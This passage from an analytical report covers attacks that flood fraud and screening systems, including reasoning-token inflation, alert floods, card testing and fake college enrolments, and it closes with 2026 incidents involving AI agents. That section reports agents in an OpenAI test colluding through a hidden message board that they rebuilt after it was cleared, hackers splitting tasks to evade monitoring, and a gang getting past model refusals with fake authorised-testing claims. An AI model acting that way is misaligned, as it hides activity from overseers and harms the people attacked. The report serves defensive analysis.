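
An attacker can use up computing capacity by sending many ordinary requests, or fewer requests that each take much more computation. Which method is practical depends on the type of model.

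Suppose a lender's model consists of 500 decision trees, each of which makes at most six comparisons, such as whether the income is below €30,000. The model then scores any application with at most 3,000 comparisons, whatever the applicant writes on the form. Looking up the aggregated features may well take longer than this, but the lender decides how many earlier records to search. An attacker can therefore do little to make a single application slow to process and has to submit many applications to overload the system.

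If the servers can score 1,000 applications a second and honest customers send 600, the attacker must send another 400 a second, or about 35 million a day, to use up the remaining capacity. With a limit of 20 requests per account per day, that takes about 1.7 million accounts. The lender can also rent more servers, which keeps the service up but raises the bill. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* notes that attackers can exploit automatic scaling and pay-per-use billing.

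A language model is different. Suppose the lender uses one to check applicants' payslips and bank statements. The model writes its answer one token at a time (here a token is a word or part of a word, and has nothing to do with the tokens in a rate limit). Each token takes a pass through the whole model. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on what they have just read. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

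$$C\approx\kappa\,(L_{\text{in}}+L_{\text{reason}}+L_{\text{out}})$$

where the three lengths count the tokens in the input, the reasoning and the answer, and $\kappa$ is the cost per token. This understates the cost of very long responses, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. An attacker who can increase $L_{\text{reason}}$ makes a request expensive without sending a long input.

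### How much slower language models get

Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack before reasoning models existed. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that take as much time and energy as possible to process, and found that inputs of the same size could differ greatly. Their inputs often increased both time and energy by a factor of 30 on language models, but had a smaller effect on image models. A 50-character input increased the response time of Microsoft's online translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. However, they assumed that the attacker could send unlimited requests, which most financial services would not allow.

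Liu and colleagues tested ten more recent language models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their attack inputs produced responses averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as long as responses to ordinary questions. The average varied widely by model, from 2,689 to 30,924 tokens.

In both of these studies, the attacker writes the request, but a lender writes its own instructions to the model and the applicant supplies only the documents. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *OverThink* by hiding distracting material in a text that the model consults. In their most extreme result, OpenAI's o1 model went from 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, a 46-fold increase. The increase was so large partly because the questions were easy and normally took very little reasoning. On harder puzzles, the increase for the same model was six- to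 tenfold. The answers stayed about as accurate as before, so a lender that checked only the answers would not notice the attack.

Newer models did not resist the attack better. Under attack, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens, and Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues also attacked coding agents, which read files and carry out several steps on their own. In their results table, the largest increase in reasoning for each agent varied, from less than threefold for one to almost 13-fold for another.

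### What happens to everyone else

Longer responses harm other customers only if their requests run on the same computers. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time. They started with 100 short factual questions and replaced up to 10% of them with attack inputs. The table shows the results at 10% for different limits on response length.

| Maximum response, in tokens | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, under attack | Share of computing time used by the attack |
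|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64% |

With the highest limit, attack requests made up a tenth of the total but took almost two thirds of the computing time. An attack request therefore took about 16 times as long as an honest one, compared with about three times under the lowest limit. Even when attack requests made up only 1% of the total, they took 21% of the time. Part of the fall in honest requests occurred because the researchers had removed a tenth of them to make room for the attack.

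The comparison with short, honest questions also made the attack look unusually powerful. One tested model needed about 1,400 tokens for a short factual question but 12,700 for a mathematics competition problem, and the attack inputs took at most about 20,000. An attacker therefore gains much less at an organisation whose ordinary work already needs long reasoning.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, attacked their own server, which ran a small language model on four consumer graphics cards. They sent it ten attack inputs a minute, and each kept the server busy for around four minutes. By the queue formula used earlier for investigators, the server would have had to process $10\times4=40$ requests at once to keep up. After about 80 inputs it ran out of memory and many requests failed.

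They also report that throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. Their introduction gives this figure for a larger server receiving five requests a minute, which doesn't match the server in their results, so it is unclear how general the figure is. But many services let a single customer send ten requests a minute, so the experiment does show that a limit on the number of requests can fail when each request may take an unlimited amount of work.

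### Defences against expensive requests

The obvious defence is to limit the computation spent on each request instead of the number of requests. Shumailov and colleagues had already proposed a bound on worst-case performance, but it is hard to set the bound low enough. On Li, Wang and colleagues' server, a limit of 1,024 tokens per response barely helped, and a limit of 256 still left the server much slower. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable, which they considered unrealistic because it would ruin the service for users.

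That objection is weaker for a lender. A chatbot has to write essays, but a model that checks payslips may only have to report whether the stated income matches the documents. That answer fits into 128 tokens, although a reasoning model might be less accurate if the limit also cut short its reasoning.

Detecting the attack inputs seems harder. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with another language model that judged whether an input or the start of a response looked like an attack. The combination caught every input from two older attack methods but only 1.6% of those from the team's own method. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source filters for malicious instructions, and none flagged anything.

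They also tried cleaning the text before the model read it. The model normally used 540 reasoning tokens, and a generic attack raised this to 3,710. Having another model paraphrase the text reduced the count to 250. When the attacker had tailored the material to the surrounding text, the model used 820 tokens after paraphrasing and 450 after irrelevant passages were filtered out. But filtering also removed information needed to answer, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). These accuracy figures look noisy, since the generic attack without a defence apparently raised accuracy to 100%.

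Kumar and colleagues suggest using the trusted part of the input to set a limit on the model's reasoning. This suits a lender well because the lender asks the same question about every applicant. The lender could measure how many tokens honest applications need, set the limit slightly above that, and ask for clearer documents when the model reaches it. An attacker could still make the model reach the limit every time, but not exceed it.

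None of these experiments involved a fraud system, and a rough calculation suggests that the extra computation would cost a lender little. Suppose an attacker submits 500 applications a day and each causes a response of 18,759 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the price Li, Wang and colleagues list for one of Google's models, this costs the lender $94 a day. If investigators had to spend 20 minutes on each of those applications, they would need 167 hours. An attack on computation is therefore a serious threat mainly to a lender that has fixed computing capacity or needs the answer immediately.

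### When the score arrives late

Someone paying at a supermarket checkout can't wait an hour for a decision, as a loan applicant usually can. A bank therefore has to decide in advance what to do with a card payment if the fraud score doesn't arrive in time. It can approve the payment, decline it or apply a few simple rules that need little computation. Card networks offer a version of the last option called stand-in processing, in which the network answers for a bank that doesn't respond.

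Suppose scores are unavailable for an hour, during which customers make 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Approving everything would let through all 100 frauds, while declining everything would stop them but also refuse 99,900 honest payments. Simple rules that catch 40% of frauds and refuse 2% of honest payments would let through 60 frauds and refuse about 2,000 honest ones. On these numbers, either the rules or blanket approval would be better than declining everything.

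The comparison changes if the attacker caused the delay, because there may then be far more than 100 frauds. By overloading the scorer, he makes the bank replace a good model with crude rules that are easier to evade. Someone with 5,000 stolen cards could save them for that hour. If he knows that the rules allow any payment below €300, he can steal almost €1.5 million. With a limit of €50, he gets at most €250,000, but the bank refuses many more honest payments.

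The bank can limit the damage by scoring the payments later. It can't always recover the money, but it can block the cards before the next payment. It can also reserve some computing capacity for large payments, so that a flood of small ones doesn't delay their scores.

### Alert floods and learned priorities

Network attackers have long tried to overload people as well as computers. In 2001, a tool called Stick flooded intrusion detectors with traffic that matched their alarm rules, and researchers called the deliberate triggering of false alarms "squealing". Many detectors at the time examined each packet of data on its own, so a packet could raise an alarm even if it did not belong to a real connection. Producing such packets took almost no effort. A false loan application needs at least a plausible identity, so attackers may not be able to flood a lender's investigators as easily.

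The theory discussed earlier recommends choosing alerts partly at random. Tong and colleagues tested such policies on card fraud and network intrusions. They took 284,807 card transactions, of which fewer than 500 were fraudulent, and trained a detector that caught more than 90% of the frauds. They divided the frauds into types by their features. After removing the types that were easy to handle, they were left with three types of fraud and three types of alert.

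In the simulation, ordinary customers caused an average of 96 false alerts every half hour. The defender could inspect between 10 and 30 alerts in that time. Each undetected fraud cost the defender €94, €121 or €160, depending on its type. The attacker's budget allowed only one or two frauds per period.

Tong and colleagues compared their learned policy with three others. The first divided inspections evenly among the types of alert. The second inspected every alert of one type before moving to the next, in an order chosen in advance. The third, Yan and colleagues' method, also limited the time spent on each type. The learned policy had the lowest losses at every budget, usually by at least 25%. The second and third policies, both from earlier research, sometimes did worse than dividing inspections evenly because they planned for a single period while the attacker adapted over several.

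A policy trained against a clever attacker isn't always the best against a simple one. When the simulated fraudster greedily chose the most valuable frauds, Yan and colleagues' method lost 8% to 13% less than the learned policy. But a fraudster who adapted to that method could raise the method's losses by almost 18%. The learned policy was also fairly robust to wrong guesses about the attacker's resources, which changed its losses by less than 10%.

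The shortage of reviewers was far worse in the network test, which had about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. In the main comparison, the defender could inspect 1,000 of them, or about 1%. The learned policy reduced losses by about 50% compared with an even division. The intrusion detector's built-in priorities did worse than an even division, which is consistent with the objection to fixed orders.

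These results are useful to a fraud team with too many alerts, but neither test included chaff. The false alerts came from ordinary activity, and the defender knew how many of each type to expect. If an attacker increased the 96 false alerts in the fraud test tenfold, the learned policy might still choose better than the alternatives, but 20 inspections would cover about 2% of the false alerts instead of 21%.

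Chaff could also undermine two of the method's assumptions. Tong and colleagues always inspect alert types that only real attacks trigger, and subtract this work from the budget before dividing the rest. This is sensible in normal conditions, but an attacker who learned to trigger such alerts with chaff could take up investigators' time before other alerts were considered. An attacker could also distort the policy by sending chaff while the defender was collecting the records it uses to estimate the normal number of false alerts. Tong and colleagues mention that statistical methods designed to resist bad data could reduce this problem, but they did not test them.

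### Do reviewers get worse?

All these policies assume that inspections reveal the truth. Few experiments have tested Axelsson's suspicion that security staff start to ignore alarms when many of them are false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) presents a simulated alarm system for such experiments. It notes that intrusion detectors often have false-alarm rates above 95% and that researchers have published little on how this affects the people who review the alarms.

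In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked two groups of participants to decide whether simulated alarms were real. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The researchers measured the share of real attacks that participants recognised, their precision and the time they took.

Precision can differ between the two groups even if their participants are equally attentive. A participant who called every alarm real would have a precision of 50% in one group and 14% in the other. The share of real attacks that participants recognised is a better test of Axelsson's suspicion, because it doesn't fall automatically when there are more false alarms.

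*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) discusses an experiment with 51 participants and draws a more optimistic conclusion than Axelsson. It suggests that analysts get comfortable with high false-alarm rates because seeing many harmless events teaches them what normal activity looks like. This is partly opinion based on personal experience, and it is less likely to apply to chaff, since an attacker can design false alerts to look like real fraud and so mislead reviewers about what normal activity looks like.

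These experiments varied the share of alerts that are false, but the number of alerts per hour may matter more to a lender under attack. If the lender with 50 investigators receives 2,000 alerts a day, including 200 frauds and 1,000 chaff alerts, the team can spend 20 minutes on each of 1,200 randomly chosen alerts or 12 minutes on each of the 2,000. If a careful review recognises 95% of frauds, the slower method catches 114 on average. The faster method catches more if hurried investigators recognise more than 57% of frauds.

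## Records from deployed systems

Most of these experiments used simulated attackers. Records from live systems show what real attackers do, but they usually contain only totals, such as the money lost or the number of attempts blocked. A total can rise because the model has become worse, but it can also rise for other reasons.

### More fraud or a worse model

The lender's model in the earlier example catches 80% of frauds, so if 1,000 fraudulent applications arrive, 200 get through. If 10,000 arrive, 2,000 get through, although the model is just as accurate as before. If 1,000 arrive but the model now catches only 60%, 400 get through. The increase to 10,000 applications does more damage, but only the drop to 60% means that the model has deteriorated, and a review backlog is a separate problem from both.

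| Effect | What changes | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More fraud at a constant error rate | Number of attempts | Attempts and successful frauds, before and during the attack |
| Worse error rate | Share of frauds missed, or of honest cases flagged | Error rates measured the same way before and during the attack |
| Review backlog | Number of cases waiting | Alerts, completed reviews and waiting times |

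A higher error rate during a high-volume attack doesn't prove that the volume caused it, because the fraudsters may have obtained better stolen identities at the same time.

### Card testing

A thief who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards still work. In card testing, software checks each card by making a tiny payment or saving it on a website as a payment method, and the thief sells or uses the ones that work. Enumeration is the same process with guessed card numbers. The thief is testing the cards rather than the fraud model, but the model still has to score every test.

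The payment processor Stripe described a wave of these attacks in *How Stripe responded to a wave of card testing attacks*. At the peak, between February and August 2022, its fraud system blocked more than 20 million card tests a day. By Stripe's count, card testing had grown more than 100-fold since 2019. Online shops pay a small network fee for each transaction, so a million tests at a hypothetical $0.05 each would cost a shop $50,000. Stripe warns that small shops can go bankrupt within hours.

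Stripe had been slow to adapt because deploying an updated model took a day or two. It also lacked training examples, since card networks don't label payments as card tests. It cut the update time to an hour, developed its own labels and trained a model to recognise individual tests. It also added dozens of rate limiters, which blocked almost 40 million tests that year. Stripe credits its fraud system as a whole with blocking an additional 400 million fraudulent transactions, so rate limits probably accounted for only a small share of the blocked transactions. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* warns that filters based on a single sign, such as the network address, are usually not enough.

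Stripe reports that these changes halved the number of successful attacks and did not block more honest payments. Its account shows a huge increase in attempts, followed by better detection. It contains no evidence that the increase made the model less accurate or that a review backlog built up.

In 2025 Stripe announced a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, reports that the detection rate for card testing rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement claimed a 64% increase in the detection rate for attacks on large businesses. These are the same claim, since 97 is 64% more than 59. If it is right, the share of missed attacks fell from 41% to 3%. A 14-fold increase in attempts would bring the number of missed attacks back to its earlier level. Such an increase is plausible,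 given a 100-fold increase in three years.

Both figures are Stripe's own measurements. To calculate a detection rate, Stripe needs to know the total number of attacks, including those its model missed. If the model caught 970 of 1,000 known attacks, the measured rate would be 97%, but if another 500 attacks went unrecognised, the true rate would be about 65%. A detection rate also doesn't count the legitimate payments that the model blocked by mistake.

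Visa monitors enumeration every month and holds shops and their banks responsible for it. In the fact sheet for its Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa sets a threshold of at least 300,000 enumerated attempts a month, together with the condition

$$\frac{\text{enumerated attempts}}{\text{all authorisation attempts}}\ge 20\%$$

Both numbers include approved and declined payments. A shop exceeds the limit only if it meets both conditions, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a notice from the payment company Checkout.com. Visa then requires measures to reduce the risk, and since October 2025 fees may follow. A separate limit covers reported fraud and disputes. Since April 2026, shops in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region exceed it if they have at least 1,500 such cases a month and these amount to at least 1.5% of settled payments.

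The enumeration limit is lenient on small shops. One with 10,000 genuine payments a month could receive 299,999 tests, or 97% of its traffic, without reaching it. A shop with five million genuine payments would reach it at 1.25 million tests. A thief with three million card numbers could also stay under the limit by spreading them evenly over 11 shops, if those shops had no other tests. The rule puts pressure on badly protected shops, but it doesn't cap the total number of tests. The count also includes only attempts that Visa's system has identified as enumeration, according to the payment company Solidgate.

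### Spam reported as legitimate

Card testers can't label their own payments as honest, but Gmail users can mark an email as "not spam", and Gmail's filter learns from these reports. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to exploit this by reporting massive amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers supplied labels themselves, whereas in the 2008 SpamBayes experiment the organisation assigned all the labels.

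Bursztein calls these campaigns attempts, and doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether the filter let more spam through afterwards. His account shows that real attackers have repeatedly tried to raise a model's error rate by submitting many false reports, but not that they succeeded. They may have kept trying because it worked, or because false reports took almost no effort.

The first defence he recommends is to limit how much each user can contribute to the training data. Suppose honest users report 9,000 copies of an email as spam and 1,000 as legitimate, so spam reports make up 90% of the total. An attacker who uses 200 accounts to report 100 copies each as legitimate lowers this share to 30%. If the provider counts at most five reports per account, the share falls only to 82%, and the attacker needs 1,600 accounts to lower it to 50%. Alternatively, the provider could give each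 further report from an account less weight. If the $n$-th report counts $1/n$ as much as the first, 100 reports from one account have a total weight of only about 5.2.

Bursztein also suggests running a newly trained filter silently alongside the old one and comparing their decisions on the same mail. Before launch, the new filter should also correctly classify a fixed, carefully chosen set of attacks and normal messages. These checks would probably reveal a filter that had become worse overall, but they could miss damage limited to one new type of spam, especially if the fixed set contained no examples of it. Bursztein does not say which of these measures Google used against the four campaigns.

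Attackers also use feedback to make honest content look bad. In 2017, users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. Bursztein advises against penalising anyone based on user reports alone. By that reasoning, a bank should not automatically label every payment a customer complains about as fraud.

### False applicants to American colleges

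The college case is closest to the lender's situation because each fake application can lead to a payment. California's 116 community colleges admit almost everyone who applies, and many of their classes moved online during the pandemic. Fraudsters apply with stolen or invented identities, enrol in online classes and claim financial aid. The college deducts tuition and pays the rest to the supposed student. *Fraud Prevention*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, distinguishes application fraud, enrolment fraud and financial aid fraud. Each of the last two requires the one before it.

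According to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025), California's colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million in stolen aid that the colleges could not recover. If each fake enrolment came from a separate application, about 19% of the fraudulent applications led to enrolment. If successful fraudsters took an average of $3,000 each, the unrecovered aid corresponds to about 3,700 people, or 0.3% of the number of fraudulent applications.

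The table combines these losses with figures that colleges reported to the state. The colleges' figures come from CalMatters (2025) and a later CalMatters article, *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

| Period | Reported losses | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to December 2023 | About $6.5 million | $0.23 million |
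| 2024 | At least $11.1 million | $0.93 million |
| January to March 2025 | About $6.5 million | $2.2 million |
| Spring 2026, as reported by May | About $1.8 million | $0.6 million if it covers three months |

It is unclear whether screening got worse in 2024 or there were just more fake applicants to screen. The state suspected that about 20% of applicants were fake in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% over the whole of 2024. If the number of honest applicants stayed constant, there were 1.5 to 2.1 times as many fake applications in 2024 as at the earlier rates, while monthly losses quadrupled. More of the fakes may have got through, or each may have taken more money. Colleges may also have recognised more of the fraud afterwards. Chris Ferguson, a finance executive at the Chancellor's Office, told CalMatters that better detection had probably inflated the figures.

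The percentages may not be comparable either. In 2021, EdSource's *Bot attacks compound enrollment data problems at California Community Colleges* reported that anti-bot software had classed 20% of traffic to the application website as malicious. If the state's 2021 figure comes from there, the series starts with a share of web traffic and ends with a share of applicants. The records are good evidence that attempted fraud increased, but weak evidence that the error rate got worse.

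Losses then fell by about 72% between early 2025 and spring 2026. The drop may turn out to be smaller, since colleges sometimes take months to discover a fraud. In the Los Rios district around Sacramento, suspected fakes fell from 64% of applications to 12%, or from 178 per 100 honest applicants to 14. These applications had already passed the state's filter, so a better filter could explain much of the change. Officials in Sacramento and San Diego reported both fewer attempts and better detection, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

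In 2024 the state added identity checks by the company ID.me to its college application website. By the state's own count, the checks halved confirmed fraudulent applications within two weeks. About two-thirds of colleges now use Lightleap, screening software by N2N Services, while Los Angeles uses a product from Socure. According to Local News Matters, the colleges' tools look for signs such as a foreign network address or a phone number that also belongs to an applicant at another campus. The phone number check is a simple version of the comparisons across accounts discussed earlier.

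### Frauds that the colleges missed

None of these tools gave complete protection. San Diego found suspected fakes who had passed the ID.me check. Officials believe some fraudsters have also passed video interviews by using software to put another person's face over their own.

Fraudsters also exploited rules meant to help vulnerable students. When the Los Angeles district let homeless applicants leave out their address, thousands of applicants suddenly claimed to be homeless. The district now requires almost all students to verify their identity, which may exclude some homeless applicants who have no documents.

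More patient fraudsters complete one or two classes, then register for a full course load and disappear with the larger payment. They resemble the attacker in the earlier example who repaid loans to get records labelled "genuine". If a college trained a model on students who had completed their courses, these fraudsters would enter the training data as honest students. Nobody has reported this happening, but AI-written coursework would make it easier to do at scale.

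Szpaller's *Fraudsters hit Missoula College in national financial aid scheme* summarises a 2026 report by Montana's legislative auditors, which provides a rare count of missed fraud. The University of Montana discovered the problem when someone reported that a thief had used their identity to enrol. It then reviewed all its online enrolments for summer 2025 and found 94 fraudulent ones, of which 63 had received federal aid. Fraudsters took $673,745 from the university's Missoula College that year.

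The university's controls therefore failed to stop payment in 67% of the cases it later found. This rate is more informative than a figure for total losses because the review covered every online enrolment, including those that had raised no suspicion. However, it is little evidence of how volume affects a screening model, because it covers only people who had already enrolled and there is no earlier rate to compare it with. The auditors blamed the sophistication of the fraud, not the number of applications.

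### The work left to teachers

Teachers did much of the reviewing in California. The Hechinger Report says staff at Southwestern College had to find fake students before the third week of the semester, when the college pays out aid. A counsellor there said teachers spent the first weeks working out who was a bot instead of helping struggling students.

CalMatters followed a class at Berkeley City College that started with 35 students. The teacher, Heather Dodge, asked each of them for an introductory video and removed several who didn't send one in the first week. Four others sent generic text, and she hesitated to remove them because they might have had technical problems. After the first week she could no longer remove them herself. The district eventually removed two, but the other two were still in the course and "under review" when CalMatters published its article. Fake students also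 took places that real students needed to graduate.

These accounts show that the flood created a lot of extra work and that some cases stayed open for months. They don't include the number of cases waiting or the average delay, so they can't show how large the backlog was. They also suggest that a college may hesitate to remove half a class if its funding depends on enrolment.

### Honest students who get flagged

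Since 26 April 2026, the US Department of Education has screened applicants for federal student aid while they fill in the application form, the FAFSA. *Federal Student Aid Releases Technical Guidance on FAFSA Fraud Detection* (2026), from AACOM, an association of osteopathic medical colleges, explains that the system sorts applicants into four risk levels. Those at the "high" level must confirm their identity before the department processes their form. Forms at the "highest" level get a reject code.

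A college doesn't have to do anything about either group unless a student contacts it, according to *FAFSA Fraud Detection Details Released* by NCAN, a network of organisations that help students get into college. Since 3 May, the college's financial aid office can then check the student's identity and clear the case. This protects staff well from floods of fake applications, because fake applicants who never get in touch take up none of the office's time. But an honest student who doesn't understand the message, or has no documents at hand, may lose the aid without anybody looking at the case.

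Federal Student Aid acknowledges in *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) that one college could clear a student and another could then record that the same student had failed the identity check. It expects this to be uncommon.

It is unclear how many honest students have to go through this. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) mentions only "a small portion of applicants". *FAFSA Fraud Checks Hit Low-Income Students the Hardest*, from the commercial advice site GradPilot, criticizes the department for publishing neither the share of applicants flagged nor a false positive rate. Even a 1% false positive rate would affect 10,000 of every million honest applicants. The audit scope in the California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* includes whether the colleges' tools could shut out legitimate students. Without figures on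 how many honest applicants are flagged, a fall in fraud losses can't show that screening has become more accurate, because a system can also reduce losses by turning away more honest people.

### Selection problems

An organisation can record only the fraud it notices. If 1,000 fraudsters receive aid from a college each year and it later discovers 20% of them, it records 200 cases. If better investigations raise that share to 40%, recorded fraud doubles to 400 cases, although the amount of fraud has not changed. The opposite error is more dangerous. A high-volume attack that made a model worse could reduce the number of frauds the organisation detects, so fraud would appear to be falling.

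Figures for *prevented* fraud have a different weakness, because they depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced that it had prevented $1 billion in student aid fraud since January 2025 and discovered nearly $90 million in fraudulent payments. Its nationwide identity checks had flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities in their first week in June. But many of these applicants might have failed a college's own checks anyway, or never enrolled.

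In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Education's *Victories for American Taxpayers* attributed $171 million of the prevented fraud to California. The state's community colleges had reported losing just over $30 million since the start of 2024, less than a fifth of that amount. Jory Hadsell of the Chancellor's Office said the federal policy had made no difference because most colleges were already doing these checks. N2N's chief executive said there was no basis for the $171 million figure and estimated that his company had prevented over $34 million in fraud since the previous summer. His estimate covers only the colleges that use his software, and he has an interest in the result.

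Companies and public bodies also choose which results to announce. The Rancho Santiago Community College District (RSCCD) in California issued a news release when its fraudulent enrolments fell from over 14,000 to under 3,000. Stripe described the 2022 attacks after it had halved the number that got through. A bank whose model had become much less accurate during a coordinated attack would have little reason to publish that, and doing so could encourage further attacks. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that such failures don't happen.

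Vendors have the opposite incentive, because alarming attacks help sell their products. NeuroID's *The 3 Most Dangerous Fraud Attack Strategies of 2025* (2025) describes an attack on a lender that looks like a real case of chaff. A large, obvious spike of bot traffic hit the lender's application form, and then a small group of human fraudsters became more active. NeuroID, which sells software for telling bots and human fraudsters apart, concludes that the bots were a distraction.

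It may be right, but it gives no figures for alerts, reviews or losses. The same pattern could appear if two unconnected groups attacked the lender, or if the human fraudsters exploited a weakness that the bots had found. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that investigators missed a larger share of the human frauds during the spike than before it, and that this happened again in later spikes.

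## Case reports and expert warnings about AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps on its own. In principle, a group of agents could run almost any of the attacks described so far, and several researchers have warned that agents would do this better than older software.

### What researchers mean by a swarm attack

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses "swarm attack" for attacks that draw their strength from many decentralised agents. Its present-day examples are distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of computers flood a server, and brigading, in which groups of people or bots vote down harmless posts. No single computer in a denial-of-service attack needs much bandwidth, so a defence designed to stop one powerful sender fails. The term also covers agents that each collect a harmless-looking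 piece of information and then combine the pieces.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines swarm attacks similarly, as attacks in which fleets of agents pool their resources to overwhelm a target or search together for its weaknesses. A flooding attack is therefore one kind of swarm attack, but a swarm that divides up a search may send very little traffic to any one place.

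Both groups argue that agents would be more dangerous than botnets because agents can adapt. Hammond and colleagues point out that human hackers lose time coordinating, while botnets follow fixed strategies. Agents could change their plans, collude and split up tasks to avoid detection. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that large automated attacks long predate AI agents, but expect agents to be more flexible and to need less human supervision.

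Suppose a script submits 1,000 false loan applications with the same invented employer. The lender notices after 20 and blocks the other 980 with one rule. Now suppose AI agents submit the applications, share information about every block, and change whatever gave them away. If the lender needs 20 applications to spot each new pattern, it has to write 50 rules to deal with all 1,000.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because the card-fraud program by Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues also learned from blocked payments, without using a language model. A language model adds the ability to handle steps that nobody programmed, such as a new identity check or an investigator's email. Agents that run on the same model may also write similar applications, which would help a lender that compares them. Neither definition comes with a measurement of how much adaptation helps an attacker.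 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call their approach anticipatory, meaning that it covers threats not yet widely seen in practice.

### Four incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 made the warnings seem less hypothetical. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in, and Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* analyses what it implies for groups of agents. In October, the security company Straiker described attacks on financial institutions in Latin America, summarised in Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). The same month, Axios reported unapproved agents in American bank accounts, a story CBS News covered in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In November, India's computer emergency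 response team, CERT-In, warned about unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

| Incident | Main source | Reported scale | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI and METR | About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack | Break-in at another company |
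| Latin America, October | Straiker | Over 400 institutions targeted | Data stolen from at least one institution |
| US bank accounts, October | Axios, partly from unnamed people | No total for the industry | No financial losses established |
| India, November | CERT-In and a government cybercrime centre | Transactions worth tens of millions of rupees | Unauthorised payments, total undisclosed |

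None of these accounts describes a risk model that became less accurate because of the number of inputs it received.

### Coordination at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. Anderson describes how one of them used filenames in a compromised package manager, a system for distributing software, to set up a hidden message board. Other agents found the board and used attack methods they read about there. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same. OpenAI once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. By METR's count, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

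Hundreds of agents can therefore share methods without a person organising them. Agents attacking a lender could likewise tell each other which applications it had approved. But in this test, OpenAI had switched off monitoring and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to follow others. The agents' goal was unrelated to fraud. Anderson says they wanted the answers to the test, while METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how it was scored.

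Anderson also reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human hackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for different agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the tasks were part of one campaign. A lender that keeps a separate history for each account can miss an attack spread across many accounts in the same way.

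It is less clear that coordination makes agents more capable. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents, once the researchers accounted for how much text the models processed. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, partly because agents working in parallel can do more before the defender responds. For example, an attacker probing a lender that delays its answers needs more queries if it sends them all at once, but finishes in far less time.

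### Break-ins at financial institutions

Straiker attributes the Latin American attacks to CyberCartel, a group active since at least 2012. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* describes how the group's system worked. One AI model coordinated the operation, while agents gathered information about targets, chose methods of attack and collected stolen data. The attackers told the models that they were doing authorised security tests. If a model refused a request, the system tried another model, and if that refused too, it ran attack code the group had written in advance. The attack thus used both scripts and agents, so the distinction between them may matter less in practice than in theory.

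According to Business Today, the figure of 400 counts institutions the group targeted, and nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, however, describes data theft from all 400. Straiker found a database with 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers, but did not name the banks. The news site The Information confirmed that it had seen records stolen from one institution. No figure has been published for the number of successful break-ins or the money stolen.

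Straiker also has a commercial interest in the story. In a press release, Straiker (2026) promotes its security products for AI agents and lists financial companies among its customers. The security company Trend Micro has identified a separate campaign since April 2026 that used AI agents against financial organisations in Brazil. This makes the general pattern more believable but doesn't confirm Straiker's numbers.

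The 4,493 records come to about 11 per target, so even if all 400 attacks took place, no single bank would have faced a high-volume attack. The attackers used automation to reach many institutions, and they wanted passwords and customer data rather than a wrong score from a fraud model.

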